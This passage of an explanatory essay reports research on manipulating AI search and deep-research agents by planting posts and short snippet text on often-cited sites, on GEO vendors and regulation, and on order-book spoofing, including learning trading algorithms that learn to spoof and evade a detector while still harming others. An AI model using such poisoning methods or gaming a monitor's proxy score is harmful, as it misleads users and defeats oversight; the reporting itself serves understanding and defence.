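On average, ordinary users could post on about eight of each service's ten most-cited sites. The researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 15 of the sites, opening accounts and posting were both easy or only moderately difficult, and 18 sites took minutes at most to review a post. Reddit was one of the harder sites because new users needed *karma*, points they earn when others like their posts, and moderators readily deleted posts.

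The researchers then invented a space-engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol and posted articles about it on nine sites that AI search often cites. The articles contained made-up names and figures, so an answer that repeated any of these details had almost certainly drawn on the articles. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited an article. The researchers did the same with an invented keyboard and with the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers.

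| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

*Results after seven days, from Liu and colleagues. The percentages count a service's answers only from the day it first cited an article on the topic.*

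These percentages overstate the method's reliability because of how the answers were counted. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

Existing articles about AI and programming jobs probably crowded out the planted ones. Nobody had written about the invented keyboard before, but the model could recommend plenty of real keyboards instead. Liu and colleagues don't settle on a single cause, because the topics differed in several ways.

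A second test used ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television programme, with three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one answer, and 32.4% of all the answers cited a post. The exception was an aroma storage box, whose name the services seem to have misread. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either test.

The choice of site made a large difference. For each of five little-visited travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site that AI search often cites and a matching article on a site it rarely or never cites. The article on the often-cited site always showed up in answers first. On the other sites, it took at least 20 posts before any service cited one, and on a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts led to no citations within a week. These results show why a seller might prefer an established site, though this isn't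 a fixed rule, since the hot-dog page on Germain's personal website did much better.

Posting more on the same site was followed by more citations, though with diminishing returns. One article on Sohu, a Chinese publishing site, was followed by 24 citations, and 20 articles were followed by 128. The single article was about one invented product and the 20 articles were about another, so some of the increase may be due to the products.

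The researchers deleted their first set of articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing them when the test ended four days later. A false post may therefore keep appearing in AI answers for a while, even if a forum removes it quickly.

Liu and colleagues say they have not shown how to change any answer or recommendation at will. For ethical reasons they avoided health, finance and politics, where planted posts could do the most damage but would also face more competition from existing pages. They didn't measure whether anybody believed the answers.

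### Thirteen words on a page that agents already read

*Deep-research agents* are AI systems that run many searches for one question and then write a long report with citations. It might seem that a single bad page would matter little among so many sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often lead back to the same pages. They define a page's recurrence as

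recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions on the topic.

The Cornell Tech researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 of its questions comparing certain products. Anyone who could comment on a page like that would reach people who had asked different questions.

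The researchers tested the effect of such a comment by simulating it, without posting anything online. They picked the user-generated page that each agent retrieved most often for a topic. Whenever that page appeared in the agent's search results, their software added about 13 words to its snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. In one case, the words added to a Reddit thread's snippet recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, for Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

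| Agent | Altered text reached the agent | Report cited the altered page | Report named the invented product or business | Named it, if the text reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

*From Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, with one altered page per topic. The first three columns of figures are shares of all runs, and the last is a share of the runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page.*

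The overall chance that a report names the invented business is the chance that the text reaches the agent times the chance that the agent then uses it, which for Co-STORM is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but these figures come from the last column, which counts mentions, not citations, and leaves out every run that the text never reached. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall share of reports that named the business to between 33% and 46%.

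Results also depended on the subject. When the text reached the agents, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page never came up.

The simulation makes the task easier than it would be for a real seller. A search engine's snippet shows only part of a long thread, and that part might not include the added text. So the researchers also added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads, where the addition made up less than 4% of what the agents read. Between 18% and 31% of all reports still named the invented business. However, the researchers had picked the pages by looking at the agents' searches, which an outsider would have to guess, and no moderator could delete the text. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger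 model might be harder to mislead.

Neither the Fudan study nor the Cornell Tech study has shown that a real Reddit comment can change a commercial chatbot's answer to a question that many other pages also address. The Fudan researchers published real posts and tested commercial services, but they didn't post on Reddit, and most of their topics were either invented or little discussed elsewhere. The Cornell Tech researchers studied ordinary questions and Reddit pages, but only in a simulation.

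### What happens without public posts

An AI company could stop its agents from reading sites where the public can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This keeps out text planted on those sites, along with everything else on them. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it worked from 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and wrote slightly shorter reports.

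The measured loss of quality was very small, with the average grade from a language model falling from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that such grades mostly reflect how well a report is written and can miss the value of first-hand experience. For instance, somebody trying to cancel a broadband contract may learn from Reddit which request works, while the company's page gives only the official procedure. Their argument is plausible, but the study doesn't measure that value, so its evidence that blocking makes reports worse is weak.

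OpenAI's Deep Research already cites very few pages of this kind. On the same 176 questions, they made up 3 of its 748 citations (0.4%), compared with 12.1% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may still read such pages without citing them. A list of blocked sites also doesn't cover smaller forums or a personal website like Germain's.

Removing only the planted text is hard. Software that looks for unnatural wording also failed, because the planted text was more fluent than real users' comments. Comparing each finished report with an unaltered report on the same question didn't help either, since the two differed by only a sentence or so. Having a language model check each user-generated snippet would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%. The researchers calculated this increase but didn't test how many planted snippets the check would catch.

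Human moderators have the same difficulty. As Tingwei Zhang pointed out in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, real people also recommend restaurants, and a forum can hardly forbid that.

### Who sells the service and who bears the cost

Liu and colleagues found 13 firms that sell GEO or similar services. Most track chatbots' answers about a client and write content meant to change them, and some also publish that content on public sites. The cheapest packages cost from $280 a year to $1,130 a month at Chinese firms, and from $29 to $2,500 a month at English-language firms.

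The researchers also made one purchase, paying a Chinese vendor $14 to get more attention for a publication about PedoSAT, a fictitious scientific imaging method. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details the researchers had made up.

The vendor used accounts that had already posted on unrelated commercial subjects, which probably explains how it got four posts onto Toutiao. The researchers' own new accounts couldn't publish there because the site requires at least 1,000 followers. Restrictions on new accounts may therefore do little to stop a vendor with old ones. But one purchase isn't enough to tell how often such services work, and PedoSAT had no competition.

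Other customers pay much more. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that some listed companies meet GEO vendors before announcing earnings. The vendors check what chatbots tell investors, then write articles giving the company's preferred account and post them across sites the chatbots draw on. They charge about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,300) a quarter and promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the earnings will see that account. Some clients also pay them to plant damaging information about competitors. The promised success rate is a sales claim, far above what either university study found.

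Estimates of the size of the GEO market are not much use, because they differ so widely that the firms making them must be counting very different things. The research firm iiMedia valued China's GEO market at $5.1 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach $91.9 billion by 2030, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. Caixin Global cites another firm that forecasts a GEO market of $7.3 billion by 2031.

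The best-documented case on Reddit involves companies that sell hormone treatments and peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that some people take for fitness or long life. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that these companies had been secretly filling r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, with posts meant for chatbots to pick up. Many of the products are sold for uses that regulators haven't approved.

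The forum's moderator later gave 404 Media an example. An apparently ordinary user asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. After other people replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator, who believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, eventually deleted the thread. It isn't known whether any chatbot recommended the app because of the thread.

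To estimate how much damage such posts could do, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech adapted 460 questions from supplement forums and had their software plant a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The planted text reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of cases, and 10% of all reports named the compound. That is well below the rates for their other topics, but each report that named the compound could point a reader towards something nobody has tested.

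Other operators have no product to sell. They publish large numbers of AI-written pages and earn a little whenever a visitor sees an advert. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, DoubleVerify counted more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier, with four times the traffic. Advert requests from their pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

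Not every request for an advert leads to a payment, so these figures don't show the sites' income. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand adverts, 834 million requests would earn all the sites together at most $834,000 a month. That is worthwhile only because the pages cost so little to produce. Advertisers often pay without knowing where their adverts appear.

GEO mostly harms people other than those who pay for it. Reddit's volunteer moderators spend their time removing the posts. Honest sellers lose customers or feel they have to buy the same service. People who ask a chatbot for a recommendation may end up with a bad product or an untested drug, and they can't easily find out that the recommendation began as an advert.

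### What platforms and governments have done

Google added no new rules when it extended its spam policies to AI answers in May 2026, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes. The main penalty is still a lower ranking or removal, which works on a seller's own website. That penalty works poorly against a Reddit comment, because Google can't lower Reddit's ranking without also losing the useful threads.

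Google treats forum comments with links meant to raise a site's ranking as spam, but a planted recommendation doesn't need a link. Its separate policy against exploiting another site's reputation exempts sites designed for users' posts. In October, Google also revised its advice to site owners on preventing spam from their users. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, reports that the advice now also covers tools for publishing shared pages, AI-generated content or small web apps. The sites that host the posts are therefore left to do much of the work of preventing spam.

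The best evidence on whether Google's measures work concerns company websites. Many firms publish lists of the "best" products in their field and put themselves first. Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 business software searches on three dates between April and June 2026. The answers cited such lists 323 times, but in 224 of those cases (69%) they didn't recommend the firm that wrote the list. They often recommended competitors named in the list instead. Ray's 69% had risen to 83% by October, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026).

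This suggests that firms gain less than they used to by calling themselves the best on their own websites, at least if they are little known. It doesn't prove that Google's measures are the reason, because Ray has no comparable figures from before the change she suspects, and well-known firms might always have had the advantage. Ray also works with companies that Google has penalized, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Meanwhile, AI Overviews cited Reddit more and more often for searches containing the word "best", which gives firms a reason to promote themselves there.

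Moderators have mostly responded by restricting what people may post. In late May 2026, r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone treatments. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that members can still discuss them in weekly threads. One thread is easier to watch than hundreds, but a seller can still leave a 13-word comment there, and honest members can no longer start their own discussions about these treatments. Reddit told 404 Media that it has sophisticated systems for detecting manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human is behind them. That should help against bots, but a person paid by a vendor to post would pass the check. Neither Reddit nor the moderators have shown how much planted material gets through.

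A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 covers some of this conduct. It forbids American businesses from creating or buying reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product, whether a person or an AI writes them. A Reddit comment from an invented satisfied customer may well count. But to enforce the rule, a regulator would have to notice the comment and trace it to the company that paid for it. A comment that only calls a restaurant the best in town may also fall outside the rule, because it doesn't clearly claim that the writer has eaten there.

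A German court has ruled that Google can be liable for the content of its AI Overviews, according to 404 Media. If other courts agree, search companies will bear some of the cost of the false claims they repeat and will have more reason to check them.

The issue became a national scandal in China. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme showed that GEO firms could get almost any product into chatbots' answers by publishing large numbers of promotional articles, as CGTN (2026) reported. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to produce more than ten articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly.

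Regulators and experts warned about AI data poisoning (Cheng, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, 2026). China's internet regulator then announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, including planting false data for AI systems to use (MLex, *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks*, 6 May 2026). A Chinese law professor told Caixin Global that the country's advertising and competition laws predate the problem, so it is still unclear what counts as abuse and who is liable.

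The broadcast alone didn't stop AI services from citing planted articles. In April, about a month later, Liu and colleagues posted about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and four of the six Chinese services they tested cited it. The regulator's campaign came too late to affect that result. Since then, Tencent's Yuanbao has reportedly used several layers of filtering, and Alibaba's Qwen has reportedly had an experimental fact-checking feature. Both cited planted articles in the April tests, so repeating those tests would help show whether the new measures work.

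## Trading algorithms

Stock trading algorithms act on new information in a fraction of a second, whereas AI search can take hours or days to pick up a planted post. Much of the information these algorithms use comes from other traders' orders, and anyone with a trading account can place and cancel an order at almost no cost.

### What the order book shows

A *limit order* is an offer to trade at a stated price, such as buying 100 shares at $10.00 each, and it stays open until somebody accepts it. A *market order* trades immediately at the best price available. The order book lists the open limit orders. If the highest price anyone offers to pay is $10.00 and the lowest price anyone will sell for is $10.01, the gap between them, called the spread, is one cent. A seller can get $10.00 now or ask for $10.01 and hope a buyer turns up.

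Algorithms read the book because it gives a rough idea of how many shares people want to buy and sell. A common summary is the *imbalance*:

imbalance = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume).

Order book imbalance usually counts only the shares waiting at the best price on each side. With 500 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. If orders to buy another 1,500 shares arrive, it rises to (2,000 − 500)/(2,000 + 500) = 0.6. A figure close to 1 suggests that the price is about to rise, and one close to −1 suggests that it is about to fall.

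*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, measures how market orders vary with this signal, using Nasdaq data from April 2023. It calls the book buy-heavy when the imbalance is above 1/3 and sell-heavy when it is below −1/3. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived about once every two seconds when the book was buy-heavy, and about once every 17 seconds when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, but traders still bought nearly four times as many shares per second as in a sell-heavy one. People who expect the price to rise would rather pay the asking price now than wait.

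A buy-heavy order book helps anyone who is waiting to sell. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), a later presentation of the same work, reports that an order to sell Apple stock at the best price had a 19% chance of trading within a second when the book was buy-heavy, 13% when it was balanced, and 10% when it was sell-heavy.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

The imbalance is a proxy for real demand, and a spoofer changes it without adding any demand. Suppose a trader's sell order is among the 500 shares on offer at $10.01. The trader adds an order to buy 1,500 shares at $10.00, intending to cancel it. The imbalance jumps from 0 to 0.6, and an algorithm that relies on it predicts a rise and buys at $10.01. As soon as the sell order has traded, the trader cancels the buy order. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes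 an alleged case in which the whole sequence took 0.6 seconds.

The spoofer makes one dollar more on 100 shares than by selling immediately, so the trick is worthwhile only if it is repeated many times or moves the price further. The main risk is that somebody fills the false order, leaving the spoofer with 1,500 unwanted shares. An order placed slightly below the best price is safer, but an algorithm that uses only the best prices won't count it.

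Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, estimated how much a trader selling 9,000 Intel shares in five minutes could gain by spoofing. In their simulation, an honest seller sold 7,200 shares with market orders, at the lower price, and only 1,800 by waiting for buyers. A spoofer who faced no penalty sold 7,200 by waiting and 4,500 with market orders, because other traders accepted false buy orders for 2,700 shares, which the spoofer then had to resell. The spoofer still made about $3,600 more than the honest seller.

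Spoofing also raised the final price by an average of 52 cents. These figures are probably too high, since the simulation assumes that other traders believe the false orders for the full five minutes. In simulations with a fine, the spoofer relied less on false orders as the expected fine rose, and stopped using them once the expected fine was large enough.

### Evidence from real markets

Public market data rarely identify who placed an order, so a researcher usually can't connect a false buy order with the real sell order it was meant to help. *Microstructure-Based Manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) avoided this problem by using Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts. According to Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's summary, the study counted an order as spoofing if it was at least twice the previous day's average order size and at least six price steps away from the market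 price. Such orders were seldom filled, but they moved prices and brought substantial extra profits. Spoofers tended to choose small, volatile companies with low share prices and less transparent managers.

Cryptocurrency exchanges have less supervision. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) studied four days of Bitcoin and Ethereum orders on Coinbase. They trained a small neural network to predict how each new order would affect the price over the next second. They calculated whether a trader who wanted to trade $100 on the other side of the book could expect to profit from placing each order as a spoof. This was true of 31% of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500.

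The 31% figure is the share of large orders that could have misled others at a profit. It doesn't show how many were spoofs, because the data didn't identify traders, and a market maker (a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell) may have honest reasons for placing several large orders at once. Some clusters of flagged orders did look suspicious, with the same round sizes at several prices within a fraction of a second, followed by trades on the opposite side.

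None of the large flagged orders was at the best price, compared with 4% of the other large orders. Fabre and Challet conclude that real spoofers stay away from the best price to avoid trading by accident. Their calculation subtracts the expected loss from such accidents, so it would tend to flag orders further from the best price in any case. But the Korean evidence also supports their conclusion and suggests that a regulator who watches only the best prices would miss a lot of spoofing.

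### Why traders keep reading the book

If false orders can fool algorithms that read the book, their owners could tell them to ignore it. Wang and colleagues tested whether they would. They simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders, each of whom had an imprecise estimate of what an asset was worth. Some strategies ignored the book. Others learned from recent orders how likely a bid at each price was to succeed, and then chose the price that maximized

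(value − price) × chance of trading.

Suppose a learning trader values an asset at 105 and estimates that a bid of 100 has a 60% chance of being accepted and a bid of 102 has a 90% chance. The expected profit is 5 × 0.6 = 3 for the lower bid and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the higher one, so the trader bids 100. A spoofer then places a huge buy order at 101 and leaves it there. Because nobody is accepting 101, the trader lowers its estimate for a bid of 100. If that estimate drops to 10%, the bid's expected profit falls to 0.5, and the trader bids 102 instead.

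The simulated spoofer kept an order for 200 units just below the best bid, while everyone else traded one unit at a time. When the other traders kept their strategies fixed, spoofing caused the learners in the smaller market to lose 184 in total, while the traders who ignored the order book gained 19. In the larger market, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. In both cases, the combined loss was less than 1% of the most that traders could have gained from trading with one another.

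The researchers then let traders choose among eleven strategies and looked for *equilibria*, situations in which no trader would do better by switching. The table shows some of the results for the larger market, where total gains could not exceed 43,526.

| Market | Learners, no spoofer | Learners, with spoofer | Total gains, no spoofer | Total gains, with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, good estimates | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
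| Less stable value, fair estimates | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Volatile value, fair estimates | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |
| Volatile value, poor estimates | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |

*From Wang and colleagues. A range means that they found more than one equilibrium. The spoofer's own profit is not included, and the difference in gains in the last row is within the margin of error.*

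In most of these markets, some traders keep learning from the order book because even a spoofed book contains many real orders. A trader who ignores it avoids being misled but loses the information in those orders. When some traders ignore the book, their trades pull the price back towards the asset's real value, which reduces the effect of spoofing on the rest. Reading the book then becomes more attractive again, so the spoofer still has traders to mislead.

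The biggest loss in the table, about 5%, came in the market where all traders stopped using the order book. In the smaller market with a stable value and good estimates, total gains were 16,929 without the learning strategies, about 18,200 with them, and 18,076 with both the learning strategies and a spoofer. Spoofing therefore reduced the book's value to traders only slightly, unless it drove them to stop using it.

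### Hiding part of the book, or reading less of it

Wang and colleagues tried having the exchange hide the best prices on each side of the order book. A spoofer then has to place false orders further from the market price, where they have less influence, and can't easily see how close those orders are to trading. This method hides other people's orders from everyone, including the spoofer, whereas secrecy in credit scoring hides the formula.

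In a market where the asset's value was stable and traders' estimates of it were poor, hiding one price on each side of the order book removed the incentive to spoof. Traders' total gains rose from about 41,790 to 41,950, recovering roughly a third of what they had lost to spoofing. In a volatile market with good estimates, hiding one price lowered total gains, and the spoofer kept spoofing in one of the two equilibria. Hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible. Hiding four prices in that market made learning from the order book so unrewarding that all the traders stopped doing it.

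A spoofer might try to uncover the hidden prices by placing small test orders. In the simulations, this took several attempts at a time, and some test orders traded by accident, so the extra effort and risk generally outweighed the gain.

The other remedy leaves the order book visible and changes how traders read it. Learners could ignore orders at one chosen price level, such as the level just behind the best price, where the false orders usually were. When nobody was spoofing, this reduced their gains only slightly, because the best prices carry most of the useful information. When traders could use this option, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their gains. A spoofer could respond by moving the false orders, but orders further from the best price had less effect, and orders at the best price would be more likely to trade.

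Wang and colleagues also had learners adjust their bids by a random amount. This made the learners more profitable in general but did little to protect them from spoofing. The researchers tested both remedies against fairly simple spoofers with a short list of strategies, so a determined opponent might find a way around them.

### Who gains when an algorithm is fooled

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a stock market with 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast ones who traded on the imbalance between its buy and sell orders. A trader following a fixed spoofing rule made an average of $48,627 a day. The order-book traders, excluding the fastest, lost an average of $158,853 each. About 3% of the ten traders' combined losses went to the spoofer, and nearly all the rest went to the traders who ignored the order book.

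Those traders seem to have gained because the misled algorithms traded at bad prices with whoever was on the other side. Byrd suggests they gained because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them, but this is less likely, since the order-book traders were already losing money as a group in the simulations without spoofing. A spoofer can therefore do damage far greater than its own profit, and most of the people who benefit may not know that anyone was spoofing.

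The damage also depends on *liquidity*, the ability to trade large amounts quickly and cheaply. Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, added a market maker to a simulation much like that of Wang and colleagues. They compared nine markets, in which the market maker made the asset more liquid by placing its orders closer together and closer to the asset's real value. They tuned the spoofer in each market, and the most profitable price for its real sell order was 10 steps above the estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 steps above it in the least liquid. Spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets and cost the learners less.

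The market maker's orders protect learners in two ways. A spoofer's large false buy order pushes prices up by making low bids look unlikely to be accepted, but the market maker's unsold offers make high asking prices look unlikely to be accepted too. The market maker also competes with the spoofer for the misled buyers. If it offers to sell for less, those buyers trade with it first, so the spoofer has to lower its price.

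Spoofers' choice of targets in Korea fits this result, since shares in small companies are usually less liquid. But Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang also cite research on the Taiwan Futures Exchange that found spoofing where trading volumes were high. Both patterns are possible if a busy market offers less profit per attempt but more chances to spoof.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof

An algorithm that learns from experience can learn to spoof even if nobody intends it to. In the model by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, a learning algorithm makes a market maker's decisions. It tries to earn money from the spread but is penalised for holding many shares, because their price might fall. In each period it can place a small or large limit order on either side, use a market order, or do nothing, and none of these actions is spoofing by itself.

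Suppose the algorithm holds more shares than its target. When the order book is balanced, a sell order for Apple has a 13% chance of trading in the next second. The algorithm happens to place a large buy order, which makes the book buy-heavy. If that order doesn't trade, the algorithm cancels it and places a sell order, which now has a 19% chance. After enough experience, the algorithm learns that placing a large buy order first often helps it sell. It can learn this from just a record of which order sequences made money, without any concept of a false signal.

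Cartea and colleagues proved that a trading algorithm can learn to spoof under two conditions. Sell orders must trade more readily than buy orders when the order book is buy-heavy, and the reverse must be true when it is sell-heavy. If these conditions hold and a large order tilts the book, the best strategy includes spoofing for some levels of the penalty. Any learning algorithm that finds the best strategy would therefore learn to spoof. Both conditions held for every Nasdaq stock they considered.

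A market maker that tolerates more risk is more likely to end up with a spoofing algorithm, because the market maker is less concerned about the large order trading by accident. A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, and with no spread there would be no reason to spoof. When two market makers both use learning algorithms, the algorithms can learn to take advantage of each other's large orders instead of cancelling them out. The proof concerns incentives, though. The researchers measured how real markets respond to imbalance, but they didn't run an algorithm on a live exchange to see what it would learn.

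In a simulation by Byrd, a trading algorithm learned to spoof. It received a reward for profit and a small penalty for each request it sent to the exchange. Byrd measured its behaviour with a neural network trained to recognize spoofing, which gave each sequence of 20 actions a score between 0 and 1.

| Trader | Detector score | Own daily profit | Average daily result of an order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
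| Fixed honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reward reduced by the detector | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with choices adjusted by the detector | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

*From Byrd. The last column leaves out the fastest order-book trader.*

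The learner that couldn't place and cancel waiting orders never spoofed. The learner with all actions available did, and it made more than the trader that followed a fixed spoofing rule. Byrd then used the detector to restrain the learner, either by reducing the reward for profits that followed suspicious sequences or by making suspicious actions less likely. Both restrained versions had low detector scores and still made about a third of the unrestrained learner's profit.

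Byrd concludes that these restrained learners avoided spoofing, but the last column shows that the order-book traders still lost around 50 times as much as they did alongside the honest rule. The learners may therefore have found something close to spoofing that the detector didn't recognize. Byrd acknowledges that a detector can only discourage behaviour it has learned to identify. A low detector score is a proxy for harmlessness, so an algorithm rewarded for keeping the score low may still do harm.

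### A law based on intent

The United States outlawed spoofing in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition includes intent because traders routinely cancel orders for legitimate reasons. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them in less than a second. A market maker has to withdraw its old offers whenever the price changes, so a ban on cancelling would make it much less willing to trade. Some economists have proposed a fee for each cancellation instead, but this would also discourage market makers.

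Prosecutors can often prove a person's intent from messages, instructions to programmers or a long pattern of one-sided cancellations. A learning algorithm leaves less evidence of intent. Its owner may have asked only for profit, and the algorithm doesn't intend anything in the legal sense. Byrd points out that guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, doesn't count reckless trading as spoofing, so a firm that carelessly released such an algorithm might not have broken the rule against spoofing. Its defense would be weaker if it noticed the pattern and left the algorithm running.

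The definition also misses some harmful orders. Cartea and colleagues found that their algorithm sometimes benefited when its large order traded, because it could quickly resell the shares while the order book was still tilted. It is hard to say that a trader intended to cancel an order if the trader was happy for it to trade. The definition may also fail to cover an order that simply expires. European rules deal with part of the problem earlier by requiring firms to test their trading algorithms for unintended behavior. Such a test could catch spoofing only if it included other traders who react to the algorithm's orders, since spoofing has no effect in a replay of old data.

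The best-known spoofing case is Navinder Singh Sarao's, who traded from his parents' house in London. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what became known as the Flash Crash. Almost five years later, the US Department of Justice charged Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. He had allegedly used an algorithm before the crash to place about $200 million of orders that suggested prices would fall, and changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Gu and colleagues put his eventual profit from spoofing at $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and was later sentenced to one year's home detention.

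The CFTC held Sarao's orders responsible for a significant imbalance in the market on the day of the crash, but Wang and colleagues note that later analysis has cast doubt on his role. The two claims are compatible, because false orders can make a market more fragile without causing it to crash. Sarao could be guilty of spoofing whether or not he caused the crash.

Byrd reports that the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. In June 2026, a hedge fund founder faced five years in prison over an extensive spoofing scheme (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*). Such penalties raise the expected fine in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's model, but they deter only people who know they are spoofing.

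### Company reports written for machines

Investors' algorithms also read text, and a company can lawfully choose its words with them in mind as long as the report isn't misleading. American companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the SEC's download records to estimate how many readers were machines, counting a visitor as one if, for example, it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads grew from about 360,000 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016.

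Companies that could expect many machine readers made their reports easier for software to process, for instance by labelling tables clearly and making numbers simple to extract. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Such reports give their readers more accurate data.

A company's choice of words in its reports is closer to gaming. Many algorithms once judged a report's tone by counting words from a list of negative terms. A 10,000-word report with 200 of these words would get a negative score of 2%. If the company replaced 50 of them, for example by writing "sales were lower" instead of "sales declined", the score would fall to 1.5%, but a human reader would learn the same facts.

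To test whether companies did this on purpose, Cao and colleagues used a change in the lists. Investors had long relied on a general-purpose list from Harvard, which counted ordinary accounting words such as "liability" as negative. In 2011, the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial reports, which soon became standard. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on words from the new list compared with words found only on the Harvard list, a divergence that had not appeared before 2011. A general improvement in business, or a fashion for cheerful writing, should have reduced the use of words from both lists.

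The effect was stronger among companies that needed to raise money from investors and weaker among those at greater risk of being sued. This fits the theory of strategic users, since companies raising money have more to gain from a favourable score and those at risk of being sued have more to lose from an overly positive report. Cao and colleagues also found that managers of companies with many machine readers sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, according to voice-analysis software.

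Swapping single words is less useful against language models, because they take account of context. BERT, which Google released in 2018, can recognize that "sales were lower" is bad news. But Cao and colleagues found that companies responded to BERT too. After its release, those with many machine readers wrote reports that BERT rated as less negative. These companies may have changed only their phrasing, which can also sway newer models. In Nimase and colleagues' tests, a more confident tone alone moved products up the rankings.

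An investor who asks a chatbot about a company's results also gets an answer based on more than the official report. Some of the other material comes from the Chinese vendors that Caixin Global described. Readers may not be able to tell who paid for a vendor's articles, whereas a company's managers sign its official report and can be sued if it is false.

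## Whether more capable AI is harder to game

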